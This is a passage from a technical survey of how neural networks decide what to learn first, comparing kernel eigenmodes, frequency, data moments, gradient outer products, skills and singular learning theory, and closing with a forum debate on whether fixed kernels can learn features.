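| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 cut the weights' distance from their starting point by a factor of more than seven with almost no loss of accuracy, but it reduced the gap between the network and the linear model by less than a fifth. Weak penalties widened that gap. At penalty strengths that preserve performance, keeping the weights close to their starting point is therefore not enough to make the linear model accurate.

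Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to forecast performance from the kernel before fine-tuning, using its condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue after adding a small ridge. They computed it from only 32 examples. They tested four choices of weights to tune, each on the same four tasks. For three of the choices, tasks with lower condition numbers always had higher accuracy. For the fourth, the two most accurate tasks were in the wrong order. Within a single task, the condition number did not reliably identify the best layers to tune. On restaurant and business reviews, for example, condition numbers ranged from 39 to 4,167, while accuracies stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. The comparison across tasks is also limited because there were only four, and they differ in difficulty for other reasons. The condition number ignores the labels, so it can't predict which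 part of a task the model will learn first. To test whether the kernel can predict this, one could split the labels of a single task along the pretrained kernel's eigenvectors and record when the model fits each part.

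## Other ways to decompose what is learned first, and the dispute over them

Besides splitting a target along a kernel's eigenvectors, researchers have divided targets by frequency, by the statistics of the data, by the input directions that matter and by skill. Singular learning theory instead ranks whole solutions by how much volume they occupy in weight space. In simple settings, several of these approaches agree with the kernel's eigenmodes, so the cases where they disagree are more useful for comparing them.

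### Frequency

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) introduced the name "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons on a sum of ten waves on an interval, with frequencies 5, 10, ..., 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 at the lowest frequency to 1 at the highest.

In the run with unequal amplitudes, one network learned ten parts, whereas each network in the kernel experiments learned one mode. A tenfold difference in amplitude did not change the order. The weight matrices grew as the network fitted the higher frequencies, so the run was probably not lazy. In the two-mode model, the network learned the mode with the larger coefficient first. Turnbull and colleagues' equations rank parts by the coefficient times the square root of the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues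 fall as $1/k^2$, as they do on a circle, that product is the same for all ten waves, yet the network did not learn them together. But the equations describe gradient flow on polynomials of separate Gaussian coordinates, and Rahaman and colleagues used Adam on a single coordinate. The mismatch therefore only hints that the kernel's order is less sensitive to amplitude than the equations predict.

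Frequency is hard to use beyond a few input dimensions. Fourier coefficients take too much computation on MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, so Rahaman and colleagues used the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel instead. They added label noise concentrated in the low-eigenvalue eigenfunctions, and the network matched the clean labels at around iteration 200, before it learned the noise. Their evidence on real images is therefore about kernel eigenmodes, for a kernel that doesn't come from the network. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias relative to the eigenfunctions of any suitable operator, so under that definition a claim that networks learn low frequencies first must also specify the operator.

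Frequency is ambiguous even in two dimensions, because it can be measured across the plane or along the curve where the data lie. Rahaman and colleagues placed inputs on a flower-shaped curve with $L$ petals, whose distance from the centre at position $z$ along the curve is $1+\tfrac12\sin(2\pi Lz)$. With 20 petals, the function $2(\|x\|-1)$ is a cone over the plane, but it oscillates 20 times along the curve. A network can therefore produce a high-frequency signal on the curve from a low-frequency function of its inputs. As the number of petals grew, the network learned the same high-frequency targets more easily.

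Nor do low frequencies always come first. Basri and colleagues' network without bias terms learned frequency 4 and never learned frequency 3. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes spectral bias as a bias towards the principal patterns of the dataset, which happen to be low frequencies in the usual examples. Suppose the inputs first pass through random waves $\sin(wx+b)$, where the phases $b$ are uniform and the weights $w$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average correlation between two inputs a distance $\Delta$ apart is

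$$\tfrac12\cos(\mu\Delta)\,e^{-\sigma^2\Delta^2/2}.$$

Its frequency content peaks at $\mu$. With $\mu=0$ the leading patterns are slow waves, and with $\mu=10$ and $\sigma=1$ they are waves of frequency near 10. In the paper's limit of a very deep, linearised network, the NTK's eigenvectors line up with these patterns, so in the second case the network learns waves of frequency near 10 first.

The training set-up also affects the strength of the bias. Ghosh and colleagues report a weaker bias for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU than for smooth ones, because each neuron can contribute a kink. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) points out that a loss that includes the derivative of the output gives high frequencies more weight. For a fixed kernel on a circle, if the loss is the squared derivative of the residual, the learning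 rate of frequency $k$ becomes $k^2\lambda_k$. With Basri and colleagues' eigenvalues for a network with bias terms, frequency 14 takes 431 times as long to learn as frequency 1 under the ordinary loss, but only 2.2 times as long under the derivative loss with the same kernel. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026), which studies networks that map one function to another, cites evidence that the bias also depends on the optimiser.

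### Moments of the data

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt argue in *Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity* (2023) that networks learn the statistics of their data in order of complexity, with averages first, then covariances, then higher moments (averages of products of three or more inputs).

A Taylor expansion shows why this might happen. Let the labels be $y=\pm1$, and write the network's output as $f(x)=f_0+g\cdot x+\tfrac12x^\top Hx+\dots$. The labels enter the squared loss only through

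$$\mathbb E[y\,f(x)] = f_0\,\mathbb E[y]+g\cdot\mathbb E[yx]+\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big(H\,\mathbb E[yxx^\top]\big)+\dots$$

When the two classes are equally common, $\mathbb E[yx]$ is half the difference between the class means. A network with small starting weights responds mostly to this term early in training, as in Rawal and DeWeese's theory.

Refinetti and colleagues trained image classifiers on synthetic copies of CIFAR-10 that kept only each class's mean and covariance. Early in training, these classifiers did about as well on real images as a classifier trained on the real ones, but they fell behind later. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose and colleagues (2024) altered real images so that the low-order statistics of one class matched those of another. Networks early in training classified the altered images as the second class. The paper also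 reports evidence for the same learning order in language models, where the frequencies of single words and short word sequences correspond to low-order moments. These interventions are strong evidence because changing one statistic changed the network's answers.

The decomposition is coarse, however. A CIFAR image has 3,072 input values, so a single covariance matrix has 4.7 million distinct entries, and moment order doesn't rank them. For Gaussian data, moment order amounts to sorting the kernel's Hermite modes by degree and ignoring their eigenvalues, so it can conflict with the kernel's own order, which follows the eigenvalues. In the earlier example with variances 0.1 and 0.005, a fixed kernel learns the square of $z_1$ before it learns $z_2$, whereas moment order puts every linear part before any quadratic one. Natural images have very unequal variances, so such conflicts should be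 common. The learning times that Karkada and colleagues measured in separate networks followed the eigenvalue across degrees, which favours the kernel's order.

### Input directions

The *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) describes which input directions a network's output depends on. Take the gradient of the output with respect to the input, multiply it by its own transpose, and average over the data:

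$$G=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top\big].$$

A direction along which the output never changes has eigenvalue zero. For the staircase $z_1+z_1z_2$ on 100 Gaussian coordinates, $G$ has eigenvalue 2 along $z_1$, 1 along $z_2$ and 0 along the other 98.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024) found that in trained networks the average gradient outer product (AGOP) $G$ aligns with $W^\top W$, where $W$ is the first layer's weight matrix. They call $W^\top W$ the neural feature matrix and the proposed relation the neural feature ansatz. Simon and colleagues describe the ansatz as heuristic and inexact, but often strikingly accurate for the leading eigenvectors of $W^\top W$, with similar relations in deeper layers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used it to build a learning method without a network, which fits a kernel regression, computes its AGOP, stretches the inputs with that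 matrix, and repeats. Unlike a fixed kernel, the resulting kernel adapts to the target.

The AGOP splits a target by input direction, so it cannot separate parts that lie along the same direction. For any linear function $\beta\cdot x$, the AGOP is $\beta\beta^\top$, which has a single non-zero eigenvalue. The two-mode model learns $3x_1+x_2$ in two clearly separate stages, but the AGOP of that target gives only one direction, $(3,1)$.

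Alignment between the two matrices may also be weak evidence of learning. For a single ReLU neuron, $\nabla_x f$ is $a\,w$ wherever the neuron is active, so $G$ is a multiple of $ww^\top$, which is also the neural feature matrix. The two are therefore proportional before and throughout training, whatever the target is.

In other networks, $W^\top W$ and $G$ can become less aligned during training. In the two-mode model, $W^\top W$ is diagonal with entries $u_1$ and $u_2$, while $G=uu^\top$. Their leading eigenvectors are 2 degrees apart at time 1.33, when the first mode is half learned, and 18 degrees apart by the end of training, when the loss has fallen from 1.57 to zero.

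Nyström (2026) studied this problem for general networks in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*. The ansatz holds exactly for fully connected linear networks whose layers start out balanced, but earlier work had found nonlinear counterexamples. Nyström therefore tested the weaker condition that $G$ and $W^\top W$ share eigenvectors, which is true exactly when $GW^\top W-W^\top WG=0$. The proofs show that this difference shrinks to zero only under extra assumptions, which gradient flow does not guarantee.

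The experiments agree with the proofs. Nyström trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 32 neurons on 256 two-dimensional points, using full-batch gradient descent from 20 random starts. As the loss fell from a tenth to a thousandth of its starting value, the normalised mismatch rose from 0.0134 to 0.0199 at the input layer and hardly changed in the deeper layers. If both matrices had only one non-zero eigenvalue, those numbers would correspond to angles of about 5 and 6 degrees. The matrices were thus fairly well aligned throughout, but lowering the loss did not improve the alignment. Wider networks had smaller mismatches, and networks trained on two real regression datasets gave similar results.

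The amount of alignment also depends on how the weights represent the function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function and its AGOP unchanged but alters $W^\top W$. In one of Nyström's examples, a suitable rescaling gives the two matrices exactly the same eigenvectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training noise is what pushes the weights towards alignment. But their theory concerns the kernel, whereas Nyström's matrices belong to individual layers, so the theory would not by itself explain the ansatz.

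### Skills

Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, each either learned or not, and that the network learns the most frequently needed skills first. If the $k$-th most common skill is needed with probability proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss remaining after the network learns the first $n$ skills scales roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, learning a hundred times as many skills cuts the loss by a factor of ten. Many abrupt improvements then add up to a smooth power law, which Michaud and colleagues reproduced on a toy task made of many separate parity problems.

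A fixed kernel partly reproduces the order by frequency of use. Suppose an input requires skill $k$ with probability $p_k$, and training on one skill has no effect on the outputs for another. The kernel is then zero between inputs that require different skills, and each eigenvalue for skill $k$ equals $p_k$ times its internal eigenvalue, the value it would have if skill $k$ were the whole task. A fixed kernel therefore also learns common skills first, other things being equal. But a skill needed 10% of the time with an internal eigenvalue of 0.05 has an overall eigenvalue of 0.005, while a skill needed 1% of the time with an internal eigenvalue of 1 has an overall eigenvalue of 0.01. The kernel learns the rare skill twice as fast, contrary to the order by frequency.

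Nobody has a general rule for where one skill ends and the next begins. Michaud and colleagues looked for skills in a language model by clustering next-word predictions whose gradients pointed in similar directions. Some clusters matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The matrix of gradient similarities is closely related to the trained kernel, so this method shares the kernel's main limitation of needing a trained network. Simon and colleagues list the skill model among several candidate explanations of scaling laws (the power laws that relate a network's loss to its size and amount of training data) and note that no framework yet reliably predicts the exponents in advance.

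### Degeneracy of the loss

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how many weight settings are nearly as good as a given solution. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume behaves like $\varepsilon^{\Lambda}$, apart from logarithms, and $\Lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*. For one weight with loss $w^2$, the low-loss region has length $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\Lambda=\tfrac12$. For two weights with loss $(ab-1)^2$, every pair with $ab=1$ has zero loss, and the low-loss region is a thin strip along that curve with width proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\Lambda$ is still $\tfrac12$ despite the extra weight. A smaller coefficient means a more degenerate, and in this sense simpler, solution.

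For a Bayesian learner with $n$ samples, a solution with loss $L$ has a free energy of about $nL+\Lambda\ln n$, and the learner favors the solution with the lowest free energy. The favored solution can change as data accumulate, which gives an order of learning. For example, the learner favors a crude solution with loss 0.01 and $\Lambda=10$ over an exact one with loss zero and $\Lambda=20$ until about 9,100 samples, and the exact one afterwards.

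Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained networks with 1,024 squaring neurons to add modulo 53 and estimated the coefficient during training, averaging over 100 random starts. The networks fitted the training pairs early. The coefficient then rose to a peak and declined as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed. The estimate uses only training data, so it is a useful signal of generalisation when there is no test set. Cullen and colleagues interpret the decline as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler one that generalises.

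However, their formulas do not support this interpretation, so the evidence for it is the measured curve. For width $m$ and modulus $p$, the formulas give a coefficient of $\tfrac12m(3p-1)$ for the generalising solution and at most $\tfrac12pm$ for the memorising one. At $p=53$ and $m=1{,}024$, these are 80,896 and at most 27,136, so the supposedly simpler solution has the larger coefficient. Only the memorising formula treats the hidden weights as frozen, so the two values are for different models. Cullen and colleagues call the generalising value a generic reference and allow that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons. It would have to use fewer than 344 of the 1,024 for its coefficient to fall below 27,136.

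They also state that the theory covers Bayesian learning with growing data, whereas grokking happens over training time on a fixed dataset. Their analysis addresses which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, but not when gradient descent will reach it.

Unlike the kernel, the coefficient does not change when the same function is rewritten with rescaled weights. If the three-weight neuron has all its weights at 1, doubling both input weights and halving the output weight leaves the function unchanged, but the eigenvalues of its kernel on $A$ and $B$ go from 3 and 1 to 8.25 and 0.25. This invariance is useful for measuring a function's complexity. It makes the coefficient less useful for predicting the order of learning, because the rescaled neuron learns the common level and the difference at more unequal speeds.

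### Comparison

The kernel rows of the table refer to the empirical NTK. "Unique" means that two people applying the method to the same network and data would get the same parts.

| Decomposition | Fixed before training? | Unique? | Uses the target? | What it predicts | Readable by a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-kernel eigenmodes | Yes | Except where eigenvalues tie; with several outputs, depends on how one combines them | No | Order and times in the lazy regime; often the order alone otherwise | On symmetric or nearly Gaussian data |
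| Trained-kernel eigenmodes | No | Same exceptions | Yes, through training | Further training, if the kernel has settled | Sometimes, usually with a list of known features |
| Fourier frequency | Yes | Once someone chooses coordinates | No | Order, in many settings; times only with a kernel's help | In a few input dimensions |
| Moments of the data | Yes | By degree only | Yes, through the labels | Order | Means are; higher moments hardly |
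| AGOP | No | Except where eigenvalues tie | Yes | Neither; it describes the directions in use | Often, for images |
| Skills | Only if someone lists them in advance | No | Yes | Order, and the shape of the loss curve | Usually |
| Degeneracy | No | Yes, but it gives one number per solution and no parts | Yes | Which solution a Bayesian learner prefers | No |

Of the methods that give learning times, only the initial kernel does so before training, and only in the regime where it barely changes. However, it ignores the target. The moments use the target and can also be computed before training. In the two-mode model, the initial kernel ranks $x_2$ first, while the correlations $\mathbb E[yx]=(3,1)$ correctly rank $x_1$ first. These correlations are also the singular modes in the theory of linear networks. Turnbull and colleagues' ranking by coefficient and eigenvalue combines information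 from the target and the kernel.

### What should a kernel account explain?

Part of the dispute over kernels is about whether a fixed kernel can explain neural networks at all, rather than about the order of learning. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it cannot. "GP" stands for Gaussian process, which here means the random function that an infinitely wide network computes before training. Conditioning that function on data gives regression with a fixed kernel, as the NTK limit does. In both limits, the post argues, the functions that the hidden neurons compute do not change during training, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist at the start. A fixed kernel therefore gains almost nothing from pretraining, because it can carry only a different starting function from one task to the next.

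The commenter johnswentworth objected that a proof about a single gradient step might not hold at convergence, but withdrew this after reading the argument in Jacot and colleagues' paper. He also objected that features may be combinations of many neurons, which could change even if each neuron barely does. The post's author agreed that some combinations change, such as the one that tracks the output, but expected almost all others to stay the same. johnswentworth also pointed out that a better starting function can affect which solution a kernel method reaches when many fit the data.

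The reply to that point was that the benefit is very narrow, because a feature has to relate to the output in the same way in both tasks. If the new target is the old one with its sign flipped, a fixed kernel that starts from the old solution has twice the initial residual, and four times the initial loss, of one that starts from zero. Regression with a kernel that has aligned with the old target would benefit from that alignment whatever the sign.

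johnswentworth's remaining argument was empirical. He thought that kernels matched networks well enough on the original task to capture whatever matters there. The post's author answered with a study in which regression with the empirical NTK lost to ordinary training by 0.5 percentage points on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on part of ImageNet. johnswentworth replied that this moved him moderately towards the post's view. So on this part the two sides agreed about what would count as evidence. Later results have mostly gone the post's way. Damian and colleagues' retraining experiment, for example, showed the kind of transfer that the post says a fixed kernel lacks. The thread also ended with a suggestion that fine-tuning is movement in the tangent space around a pretrained network, and Malladi and colleagues later found that this is roughly right for many small classification tasks.

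Other LessWrong commenters questioned whether a theory of generalisation needs to include learned features. They argued that Bayesian learning multiplies a prior by a likelihood and never builds a car detector, and that a prior that reproduced a network's errors on unseen data would be a useful theory even if it didn't describe hidden neurons. One of them proposed that learning features mainly lets a network be narrow and does not improve how it generalises. Their opponents replied that researchers can find neurons that detect curves or dogs' noses and see that these contribute to the network's answer, so a good theory would probably have to account for them in some form.

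The point about standards seems right to me as logic, and the trouble lies in the facts.
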